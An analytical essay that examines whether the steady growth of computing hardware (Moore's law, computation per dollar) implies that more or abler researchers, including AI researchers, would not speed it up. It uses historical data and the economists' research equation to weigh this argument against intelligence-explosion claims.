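# Does the growth rate of computing hardware depend on how many researchers work on it, how able they are and how much computing power they have?

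## The argument from steady growth

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the microscopic switches that carry out a chip's arithmetic, and for half a century engineers fitted more of them into the same space. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is a 33-million-fold rise, or almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years.

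Over the same decades, the industry hired many more researchers, learned a great deal about making chips, and gave its engineers far faster computers, but the pace stayed roughly the same. Some people conclude that the pace does not depend on any of these things, in which case smarter AI would not speed up the hardware that its successors run on. Others reply that the pace held only because the industry kept adding researchers, knowledge and computing power. The two sides agree on most of the history but disagree about how fast hardware would have improved if the industry had added less or more of these.

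### Growth rate and level

The level of a technology is how good it is at a given time, for instance how many transistors fit on a chip. Its growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises each year. A level that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year, because 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2. Anything with a constant growth rate grows exponentially, and either the yearly percentage or the doubling time specifies how fast it grows.

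Three imaginary lines of chips all start at 1,000 transistors and reach 2,000 after two years. The percentages in brackets are yearly growth rates over the preceding two years.

| Year | Same number added each time | Same growth rate | Rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 (41%) | 2,000 (41%) | 2,000 (41%) |
| 4 | 3,000 (22%) | 4,000 (41%) | 8,000 (100%) |
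| 6 | 4,000 (15%) | 8,000 (41%) | 64,000 (183%) |
| 8 | 5,000 (12%) | 16,000 (41%) | 1,024,000 (300%) |

Moore's law belongs in the "same growth rate" column. The engineers in that column add 8,000 transistors between years 6 and 8, eight times as many as in the first two years, but the growth rate stays the same. People often call this "accelerating progress", and in absolute terms it is. Thorstad points out that "growth rate" usually means relative growth, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Only the last column accelerates in relative terms, and relative growth is what matters for the dispute over AI.

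A steady growth rate can be slow or fast. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold improvement takes almost 350 years at 2% a year; with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. An improvement can also raise the level without changing the growth rate. If one trick made every chip 30% better and nothing else changed, the industry would be permanently about nine months ahead of its old schedule.

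Whether growth was steady also depends on the measure. The number of transistors per chip kept multiplying through the 2010s, but the cost of each transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*.

### How a chip gets better

Manufacturers print circuits with light. Lenses project a pattern onto a coated slice of silicon, chemicals etch away the exposed parts, and another 40 to 50 steps follow over several months, according to Algorithmica's *Modern Hardware*. Process engineers work out how to make the printed features smaller but still reliable, which allows higher speeds, lower power use and a lower cost per chip. Designers decide what to do with the extra transistors, and factories, which now cost billions of dollars each, have to mass-produce the chips. "Hardware research" here covers all of these jobs, though they need different resources.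 Design is largely thought and simulation, whereas process work needs a lot of physical experimentation, as Jed Harris, who had worked in process engineering at Intel, noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008).

### Good's claim

The idea that machines could break away from steady growth goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the famous version of the argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could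 design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

That last step doesn't follow just because each machine can design a better one. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself and always takes a year to do it. The machines improve without end, but at a constant 10% a year, which is steady growth like that of Moore's law. For growth to keep accelerating, better machines must also design their successors faster or make larger improvements. Good therefore assumes that more research ability produces faster progress. He writes that the result would "unquestionably" follow, but gives no argument for this assumption.

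Later writers tried to make the assumption explicit. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", under which a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. If each generation takes the same amount of time, this gives only the steady 10% chain. Most authors describe much faster growth. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

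Returns might also fall well short of proportional. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses computer chess as a warning. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines worked the same way, machine intelligence would also grow barely faster than a straight line. The example is weaker than it looks because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight-line rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Whether returns look poor therefore depends a good deal on how playing strength is measured.

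In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sorts the possible outcomes by how much extra thinking ability each investment of thinking ability returns. Poor returns give a "fizzle", high returns an "explosion", and returns in between what he calls "combustion". The case for combustion is based on history. The world is already full of clever agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and its economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, there is no reason to expect anything different from machine intelligence. Yudkowsky, who does not share the view, attributes it loosely to the economist Robin Hanson. The argument from steady growth applies the same reasoning to chips instead of the whole economy.

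### The argument in five steps

1. For decades the growth rate of computing hardware was steady.
2. Over the same decades the inputs to hardware research rose: the number of researchers, perhaps their quality, the stock of accumulated knowledge, and the computing power at their disposal.
3. So the growth rate does not depend on those inputs.
4. AI systems that do hardware research would be more of the same inputs.
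5. So AI researchers would not raise the growth rate.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims that anyone can check against data. Research effort rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Step 3 is an inference from the first two steps, and doubts about the data matter only to the extent that they weaken it. Step 4 is partly a prediction about what AI researchers will be like and partly a decision about what counts as "the same". Step 5 follows logically from steps 3 and 4, so anyone who rejects it has to reject step 3 or step 4.

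The conclusion is also limited to chip technology, the subject of the five steps. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* lists better software, better chip technology and more chip production as separate ways to increase the computing power that AI can effectively draw on, and Good's loop could operate through any of them. An explosion driven by software alone would need a separate rebuttal.

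Magnus Vinding comes close to this argument in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Computers have beaten people at some mental tasks since about 1950 and do a growing share of the work of developing new technology. Vinding argues that if human thinking were the main limit on progress, growth rates should have been rising as machines took over more of that thinking, but they have been falling. He infers that thinking is one bottleneck among many, alongside energy, manufacturing and specialised equipment, and expects progress to continue roughly along existing trends even once AI surpasses people at every mental task. He calls each piece of his evidence weak on its own. His position is also milder than step 3, because relieving one of many bottlenecks still helps until another one limits progress.

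### Where the inference can fail

The weakness in step 3 is that constant growth with rising inputs is what one would see if inputs made no difference, but also if each further improvement took more work than the last. Similarly, if a car holds a constant speed while the driver presses the accelerator further down, the pedal may do nothing or the road may be getting steeper.

Tim Tyler, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, took steady growth as evidence for the opposite of step 3. He thought that chips help people all over the world make better software and components, which help Intel make better chips, and that without this loop there would be no steady advance.

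Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for how progress gets harder as a technology advances, here called the research equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, traces it to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. In the equation, a technology's growth rate rises with research effort, meaning the effective number of researchers, and falls as the technology advances. Each effect has a parameter that must be estimated. The duplication parameter is how much extra researchers working at the same time add to progress, given that some of them will repeat or obstruct each other's work. The difficulty parameter is how quickly further improvement gets harder. Thorstad compares this difficulty to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and the remaining ones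 are deeper and warier.

This equation can produce steady growth in two simple ways. Effort and difficulty might both have no effect, as step 3 requires, or effort might have raised the growth rate while difficulty lowered it by the same amount. The second balance could last fifty years without being a coincidence, because the equation corrects departures from it when research effort grows by a constant percentage each year. If the technology gets ahead, difficulty rises faster and slows it down; if the technology lags, difficulty rises more slowly and effort catches up. The growth rate settles at a constant value, which is higher when research effort grows faster. If the industry stopped expanding its research, growth would therefore decline under the second explanation but stay the same under step 3.

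### Four meanings of "smarter researchers"

Step 4 treats AI researchers as more of what the industry already had. This is hard to assess because "smarter researchers" could mean more people, people with greater ability, people who think faster, or people with better tools.

Adding people increases the hours of work done per year, but this helps less when one idea must be worked out before another. In Yudkowsky's example, ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Hutter (2012) observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a larger population may well produce more inventions without any individual in it thinking better than before.

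Extra time or extra workers cannot always make up for lower ability. No number of chimpanzees would design a chip, however long they worked. The ability that matters for hardware is researcher quality, meaning how much one researcher achieves in a given time with given tools and knowledge, which is not quite the same as intelligence. Thorstad grants that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing, yet they were much less capable of designing intelligent machines.

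Someone who thinks faster has the same ideas in fewer days, but the rest of the world does not speed up. Hutter notes that an agent running fast in a slow environment has more time to reflect on each observation but fewer observations to reflect on.

Tools include simulators, microscopes and computers. Yudkowsky and Harris were already disputing in 2008 how much computers matter to chip designers. Vinding argues that because some groups of people more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average, the enormous growth since then must have come mostly from tools and culture. This is decent evidence that tools matter, but weak evidence about the effect of ability, which barely varied over the period.

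The same caution applies to chips. The number of researchers grew and their tools improved enormously, but the speed of human thought did not change. It is uncertain whether the researchers became more able. Even if step 3 were correct about every input that rose, it would not establish what happens when an input that had stayed constant, such as the speed of thought, begins to change.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay points out that because brains run at a constant speed, a calendar year has always been a year of thinking. The data therefore fit "chips double every two calendar years" and "chips double every two years of researchers' thinking time" equally well. On the second reading, researchers who thought twice as fast would halve the doubling time, which is the assumption behind an equation that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Yudkowsky prefers the second reading because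 he thinks people's work, rather than the passage of calendar time, causes chips to improve. But his scenario also assumes that the researchers have robots and sensors that speed up along with their minds, which is a large assumption for an industry in which making a single chip takes months.

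## How steady the growth has been, and whether the pace was planned

Step 1 of the argument is that the growth rate of computing hardware was steady for decades. The number of transistors per chip, the measure people usually quote, has come closest to steady growth. Clock speed stopped growing around 2004, and the computing a dollar buys has grown by between 3% and 110% a year, depending on the decade and the kind of chip.

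### Transistors per chip

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years (Pillai 2013, *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*), which lowered the expected growth rate from 100% a year to 41%. Thorstad's count of 25 doublings in 50 years starts in 1972, so it leaves out most of the faster early period.

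After 1975 the trend held well. But manufacturers can put more transistors on a chip by shrinking them or by making the chip bigger, and shrinking them has become slower. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that "our cadence today is closer to 2½ years than two" (Higginbotham 2015, *Intel's tweaking Moore's Law, like Moore's Law still matters*). Slowing from two years to 2½ lowers growth from 41% a year to 32%. *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel's essay for the OECD, reports that industry sources expect the next doubling of density to take ten years, which is growth of about 7% a year.

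Even in the decades of fast growth, density rose in bursts. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found six waves of growth in Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, or about 47% a year, and then hardly changed for three years or more. Growth looks steady only when averaged over a decade or longer.

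### Speed and computation per dollar

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose about 35% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s among the machines in Nordhaus (2007), *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. In those years smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could pack them more densely and run them faster without overheating the chip. This stopped working around 2004, when chips became too hot at about three gigahertz, and manufacturers began to put several processors, or "cores", on one chip instead of raising clock speed.

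Pillai measured how fast Intel and AMD processors ran standard software. Their speed grew 28% a year from 1971 to 1989, 50% a year in the 1990s and 23% a year from 2001 to 2008. Pillai traces the two changes to different parts of the industry. In the 1990s the firms that build chip-making equipment brought out a new generation every two years instead of every three. They kept up that pace after 2000, but chip designers got less speed out of the extra transistors, because software makes poorer use of several cores than of one faster processor. If this is right, the growth rate depended on what both equipment makers and designers achieved. Pillai's model does not settle why the equipment makers sped up.

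Nordhaus went much further back, to calculation by hand. The study rates 253 devices by how fast they perform standard tasks. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Nordhaus estimates a separate growth rate for each decade from 1945 onwards. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022 using the prices of processors instead of whole computers. They also added graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI. The research group Epoch AI publishes an estimate for the newest AI chips in *Chip performance per dollar*.

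| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, computers | 1945–55 | 57% | Nordhaus |
| | 1955–65 | 53% | |
| | 1965–75 | 44% | |
| | 1975–85 | 24% | |
| | 1985–95 | 110% | |
| | 1995–2006 | 84% | |
| Computation per dollar, ordinary processors | 2000–05 | 57% | Coyle and Hampton |
| | 2005–15 | 23% | |
| | 2015–22 | 3% | |
| Computation per dollar, GPUs | 2006–15 | 39% | Coyle and Hampton |
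| | 2015–22 | 21% | |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips | 2023–25 | 49% | Epoch AI |

Nordhaus and Coyle and Hampton publish logarithmic rates; these are the equivalent ordinary percentages.

In Nordhaus's data, the slowest decade of growth (1975–85) came right before the fastest (1985–95). A dollar buys about nine times as much computing after ten years at the first rate, and about 1,700 times as much at the second. Both decades look like parts of one roughly straight line on the usual chart only because its vertical axis covers about fifteen powers of ten. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period, and its dates are uncertain because a second method put its start in the 1960s.

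Other data also show the later slowdown. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimated that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century (about 78% a year), but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years since about 2008 (15% to 26% a year).

The size of the slowdown depends on which chips and tasks are measured. In Coyle and Hampton's last period, ordinary processors improved 12% a year per dollar at running many whole-number tasks in parallel, but became 13% a year worse at finishing a single task with decimal numbers. The 3% in the table averages these with two other tests, so it is not very reliable. Buyers were also moving to GPUs, but nobody has good data on how fast. When Coyle and Hampton combine both kinds of chip into one index, growth after 2015 was 4% a year assuming GPUs spread slowly and 21% assuming they spread fast.

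AI chips have improved faster, but in jumps. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The longer-term growth rate looks much the same as the recent average. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which is growth of 49% a year for nine years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

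Some of this growth comes from changing what counts as a calculation. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts growth in the speed of AI hardware at the equivalent of 35% a year. In Epoch AI's hardware database, the raw number of operations per second on GPUs rises only about 20% a year; circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and less precise number formats supply further gains. These gains are real for someone training an AI model, since the model works nearly as well with less precise numbers. But firms can make such improvements only a limited number of times. For example, a four-bit number format can be halved only twice before it reaches one bit.

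Supercomputers have gained computing power faster than individual chips because their owners also buy more chips. The investment firm BOND, in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses Epoch AI's data to show that the leading AI supercomputers became about 2.5 times as powerful each year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips in them and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Spending on more chips therefore contributed as much to the growth as faster chips did, so the speed of supercomputers is a poor measure of progress in hardware research.

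### Prices also depend on demand

A measure of computation per dollar can change while the technology stays the same. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 delivered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, because its price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation had made each dollar worth less. Profit margins matter even more. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google builds the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit.

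Hardware prices can also rise without engineers becoming any worse at making the product. Floods in Thailand destroyed several hard-drive factories in October 2011, and storage became more expensive for a while after some thirty years of falling prices, as Muehlhauser and Rieber describe in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. In 2026 AI data centres bought so many memory chips that the chips became scarce and their prices rose. In both cases, someone who measured hardware research by price alone would record a decline.

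The opposite error, understating progress, is also possible. The official US price index for semiconductors barely fell for years, while processors kept improving. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) attribute this to a change in Intel's pricing. The index tracks each chip's price from month to month. Intel used to cut the price of old chips when better ones came out, and those cuts lowered the index. During the 2000s Intel largely stopped doing this, so buyers got better chips for the same money, but the index didn't reflect the improvement.

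The cost of making a transistor is less affected by these swings, and it fell steadily for decades. *Measuring Moore's Law*, a 2020 study by the economist Kenneth Flamm, puts the fall at 20 to 30% a year. Asterisk reports that the fall ended around 2011 and that by the 3-nanometre generation the cost had risen back to about its 2005 level.

### Faster than exponential

Over a longer period, growth seems to have sped up. In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published historical records, most of them reaching back to the nineteenth century. The records covered how much information fits in a given volume, how much a cable can carry and how many calculations a machine can do per second, along with the cost of each. Koh and Magee described all six series as roughly exponential. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the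 same data and rejected exponential growth for all six series, finding that doubling times had shortened in each.

Their main alternative to the exponential is a curve on which the growth rate rises with the level of the technology:

growth rate of A = c × A^p

Here A is the level, and c and p are constants estimated from the data. If p is zero, the growth rate is always c and the curve is an ordinary exponential. If p is above zero, as Nagy and colleagues found in every series, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year. A doubling time that starts at three years and shrinks by one month a year reaches zero after 36 years, when the curve goes to infinity. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before then.

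But other curves fit the data about as well. In five of the six series, two exponentials joined at a break scored slightly better than the hyperbola, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The difference matters for step 1 because growth could have been steady before and after a single jump, but there was no steady rate if growth sped up gradually for a century.

Nordhaus favours a single large jump in the growth rate, most likely in 1944. Computation per dollar improved by less than 1% a year before the mid-1940s and by more than 50% a year immediately afterwards. The first electronic computers date from those years, which fits the timing. The jump is harder to reconcile with the investor Steve Jurvetson's essay *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which holds that neither the Depression nor the world wars made a meaningful difference to the long-term trend. Nagy and colleagues, more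 cautiously, do not treat the breaks in their curves as technological revolutions. They cite Jurvetson's warning that one can tell almost any story by choosing where to cut a series.

The acceleration did not last. Koh and Magee's data came out in 2006, just as improvement in ordinary processors was slowing. Growth slowed over the next decade and a half, although the fitted curves implied that it would keep accelerating. Nagy and colleagues had warned that a good fit to past data might not predict anything.

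Step 1 therefore needs rewording. Transistor counts grew steadily from about 1975. Computation per dollar grew quickly after 1945, but its growth rate rose and fell several times, with no lasting trend in either direction. This variation is evidence against the rate being a constant of nature, but it doesn't yet show that researchers caused the changes.

### A limit on how fast an industry can learn

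Some researchers regard the trend as close to a constant of nature. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a study based on patents, describes Moore's law as "fundamental over the long-term" and independent of "effort" variables such as the total number of patents. This is almost the same wording as step 3 of the argument. Patent counts are a weak test of the claim, because inventors choose what to patent, and a firm can double its patents without doubling its research. It is also hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of anything else that grows by a constant percentage each year. This is why *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts based on the date were about as accurate as forecasts based on the amount produced.

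If effort makes no difference, one possible limit on the pace is how fast the industry as a whole can learn. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, coatings, etching methods, design software and factories. The people working on each of these have to see how the others' latest products behave before they can decide what to do next. Extra staff do not shorten that wait, so an industry that already has enough people would advance at the same rate however many more it hired.

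The waiting is real, but a fixed maximum is hard to find in the data. Equipment makers went from three-year to two-year generations in the 1990s, so either the maximum rose or the industry had been below it. Burg and Ausubel's waves raise a similar problem, because Intel increased density by 47% a year for six years at a time, well above the average of roughly 29% a year that includes the pauses. The learning could happen during the pauses, but that would make the maximum very hard to test.

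If there is such a limit, whether abler researchers could raise it depends on what causes the delays. If colleagues need months to interpret test results, agree on a design and explain it to suppliers, then people who think faster would shorten each round and growth would speed up. If everyone is waiting for a factory to process silicon, faster thinking would save little time, although better judgement could still reduce the number of rounds. A limit on learning would therefore support step 3 for the number of researchers, but it would not show whether step 3 holds for their speed or ability.

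### Many advances averaged together

Another explanation is that many unsteady advances add up to steady growth. A single technology typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits, which gives an S-shaped curve. *The real cost of sequencing*, a study of the computing needs of genetics, describes Moore's law as many such curves on top of one another. As one method nears its limits, another is improving quickly.

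Suppose a chip's performance is the product of many separate factors, such as the size of its transistors, the quality of its wiring and the layout of its memory. Its growth rate is then approximately the sum of the factors' growth rates. If 100 independent projects each contribute 0.4 percentage points a year on average, give or take 0.4, the total is 40% a year, give or take 4 percentage points. The total therefore varies by about 10% of its average, compared with 100% for each project.

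Computing may suit this kind of averaging unusually well. Koh and Magee (2008) found that information technology improves faster than energy technology. They argue that its products divide more easily into parts that teams can develop independently. An engine designer, by contrast, usually has to change several parts when changing one.

Not every advance is independent, though. Overheating affected all processor designs at about the same time, so averaging could not smooth out its effect. The waves in the density of Intel's chips also suggest that a few large changes matter more than hundreds of small ones, at least within one firm.

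Averaging can explain why growth was smooth, but it doesn't affect how fast growth was. If abler researchers finished each project in half the time and found new projects to replace the old ones, growth would be twice as fast and just as smooth. So if averaging explains the smoothness of Moore's law, that smoothness is no evidence for step 3.

### A pace set by plan

The chip industry also planned its progress, to a degree unusual among competing firms. US chip makers began to publish a joint roadmap in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade it had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with partners in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It listed, year by year, how small the features on a chip should be and what each kind of supplier would have to deliver. Suppliers had good reason to aim at the same date, because a company that perfected a new lens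 two years early would gain little if the matching coatings did not exist yet.

From 2007, Intel followed its own schedule, alternating between a "tick", which put an existing design on smaller transistors, and a "tock", a new design on transistors of the same size. Each step was meant to take about a year, so transistors were due to shrink about every two years. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, calls the evolution of chip manufacturing "predictable", and schedules like these must be part of the reason.

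If firms aimed at a target, the observed growth rate does not show how fast they could have gone, and the inference in step 3 is unreliable. Firms that kept to a two-year schedule by hiring more researchers as the work got harder would show rising research effort and a constant growth rate, even if they needed every added researcher to stay on schedule.

Plans cannot explain the pace of growth in the early decades. Computation per dollar had already been growing more than 50% a year for twenty years when Moore made his forecast, and *Transcending Moore's Law* says the people building computers then "did not realize that they were on a predictive curve".

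Firms did not always keep to the plan once there was one. The US roadmap of 1994 scheduled features of 0.18 microns for 2001 and 0.13 microns for 2004. According to the dates Pillai collected, Intel was selling processors with these features in 1999 and 2001. Firms could evidently go faster than the schedule when they had the equipment and a reason to hurry. Later they fell behind. The ITRS of 2002 projected rising clock speeds through 2016, but actual speeds fell well short, as Muehlhauser and Rieber note. Intel also missed its target in the slowdown of 2015, and in 2016 it replaced tick-tock with a slower three-step cycle. A firm that damages its reputation by missing its own deadline is probably not delaying on purpose.

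So the plans seem to have coordinated the industry more than they restrained it. They probably explain the regular timing of new generations, especially between about 1990 and 2010, better than they explain the growth rate over sixty years. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reports that the roadmap's successor, the IRDS, suggested in 2022 that the shrinking of features would slow down and "saturate around 2028".

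In the period when firms were comfortably meeting their targets, better researchers might only have let them do so with fewer people, unless a rival threatened to move faster. When firms were missing their targets, better researchers would have brought the next generation of hardware forward, provided that the delay came from problems those researchers could solve.

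## The number of researchers: eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Step 2 of the argument is that the inputs to hardware research rose while growth stayed steady. The best evidence concerns the number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that the industry put 18 times as much research effort into chips in 2014 as in 1971, while the number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years. The 2020 version in the *American Economic Review* has the same figure.

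### How to count researchers

Nobody has a worldwide headcount of the people who worked on chips. Bloom and colleagues instead used the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, including Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Motorola and Samsung. They divided each year's spending by that year's average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that average is $20,000, a firm that spends $20 million on R&D has 1,000 "effective researchers".

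Salaries rise as an economy grows, so a laboratory whose staff stayed the same would still spend more each year. Dividing R&D spending by salaries removes this increase. It also gives less weight to less able recruits, provided that firms pay them less. But R&D budgets also pay for equipment and materials, as an OECD chapter on this evidence points out, so the result is not a headcount. Part of the eighteenfold rise comes from this other spending. The method also misses most of the growth in researchers' computing power, since a dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971.

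Bloom and colleagues assumed that output grew at a constant 35% a year rather than measuring its growth each year. This is the logarithmic rate for a doubling every two years; the ordinary percentage is 41%. The rates below are also logarithmic, because one can add and divide them without correction. Nintil, a blog, describes the approach as taking the usual progress for granted and calculating how much research effort it took.

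Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. Assuming growth stayed at 35% while effort rose eighteenfold, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 value. It fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If growth slowed towards the end of the period, research productivity fell even further.

### What keeps growth steady

Written out, the research equation is:

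growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. If the duplication parameter, λ, is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 3/4, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 68%. If the difficulty parameter, β, is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless effort rises to compensate.

Growth is steady when these two effects cancel. If effort grows by some percentage each year, the factor S^λ grows by λ times that percentage. Meanwhile, A^(−β) shrinks by β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate therefore stays constant when

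β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S

and dividing both sides by β gives

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of S.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 5, each doubling of research effort sustains five doublings of the technology in the long run.

In this equation, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, and the size of the effort affects growth only temporarily. Suppose the chip industry had doubled its research effort overnight and then kept expanding it at the old pace. With λ = 1, growth would have jumped from 35% to 70% a year. But faster progress would have used up the easier improvements sooner. With the values estimated below, growth would have fallen to about 47% after ten years, 40% after twenty, and eventually 35%, leaving the industry permanently about ten years ahead of its old schedule. To stay at 70%, the industry would have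 had to keep expanding its research effort twice as fast as before.

An eighteenfold rise over 43 years is about 6.7% growth a year. Dividing 35 by 6.7 gives an r of about 5.2, so if λ is 1, β is about 0.19. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call dividing one growth rate by another the "naive" method and regard its results as rough estimates.

Improvements get harder to make more slowly in chips than in other technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for the productivity of the whole US economy from 1930 to 2015 as 3.1, again with λ = 1, which makes r only about 0.3. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity in semiconductors fell so fast because research expanded so fast, even though each improvement made the next one only slightly harder.

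Other estimates for hardware are lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses default values of 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for β, so r is about 1.8. With that r, effort growing 6.7% a year would sustain hardware growth of only about 12% a year. The figures are not directly comparable, because *GATE* relates the efficiency of AI hardware to dollars of investment, without adjusting for salaries.

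The choice of units can also change r. Halving the width and length of a transistor lets four times as many fit in the same area, which is two doublings in number but one halving in width. Someone who tracked width instead of number would therefore get half the r from the same history.

### Two explanations for the same record

Bloom and colleagues tested a common assumption in economics, that growth is proportional to the number of researchers and never gets harder to achieve (λ = 1 and β = 0). Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model makes this assumption. If the assumption held for chips, eighteen times the effort would have raised growth from 35% to 630% a year, and by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled every 40 days.

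The history of chips clearly rules this out, but it is compatible with both "no effect" (λ and β are both zero) and "rising difficulty" (both are positive, and growing effort made up for the rising difficulty).

Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, falls eighteenfold under both. It would fall just as much if researchers had achieved nothing, because the growth rate stayed constant while their number rose eighteenfold. The fall therefore doesn't show that improvements became harder to find, just as steady growth doesn't establish step 3.

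Firms pay for eighteen times as much research, which is decent evidence that the extra research has some effect, but this evidence has two weaknesses. First, a firm can profit from research by taking customers from its rivals, even if the industry as a whole would have advanced just as fast without it. Bloom and colleagues mention "defensive" research, which established firms do to protect their market position, as one possible reason for falling research productivity. Second, causation may run the other way. Better chips bring in more sales, which pay for larger research budgets, so steady progress could make research effort grow even if the effort added nothing.

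*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an intermediate possibility, in which improvements never get harder but growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If effort rose from the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to 180,000, growth would go from 35% to about 46% a year. Transistor counts show no such rise, but some unrelated slowdown could have hidden one this small, though hardly a rise to 630%.

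### If effort had stayed at its 1971 level

If the industry had never expanded its research, then under "no effect" growth would still have been 35% and chips would have improved about 3.4 million-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Under "rising difficulty", growth would have declined year after year. If S is constant and A is set to 1 in 1971, solving the research equation gives

A^β = 1 + β × g × t

where g is the initial growth rate, 0.35, and t is the number of years since 1971. With λ = 1 and β = 0.19, the right-hand side reaches 3.9 after 43 years. The growth rate falls by the same factor, from 35% to 9%. Raising 3.9 to the power 1/β gives the total improvement, which is roughly 1,200-fold. The industry would have reached by 2014 only what it actually reached around 1991.

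This calculation assumes λ is 1, but we can determine only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. The table shows the results for other values of λ, with β chosen each time to fit the historical record.

| λ | β | Growth rate in 2014 with effort at its 1971 level | Improvement, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 9% | 1,200-fold |
| 3/4 | 0.14 | 11% | 3,000-fold |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | 14% | 11,000-fold |
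| 1/4 | 0.05 | 20% | 83,000-fold |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 3.4 million-fold |

In the first four rows r is 5.2, and all five rows fit steady growth equally well. A high estimate of r is therefore no evidence that research effort matters much in the short run. r can still be 5 when λ and β are both tiny, and in that case freezing the research budget for decades would hardly slow progress.

Most other evidence on λ comes from outside the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their main value and check their results with 3/4, but acknowledge that economists have no agreed figure. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies, which found that returns diminish fairly strongly as research inputs increase. This suggests a value well below 1. If λ is 0.14, as in *GATE*, doubling investment raises growth by only a tenth, for instance from 35% to 38.5%.

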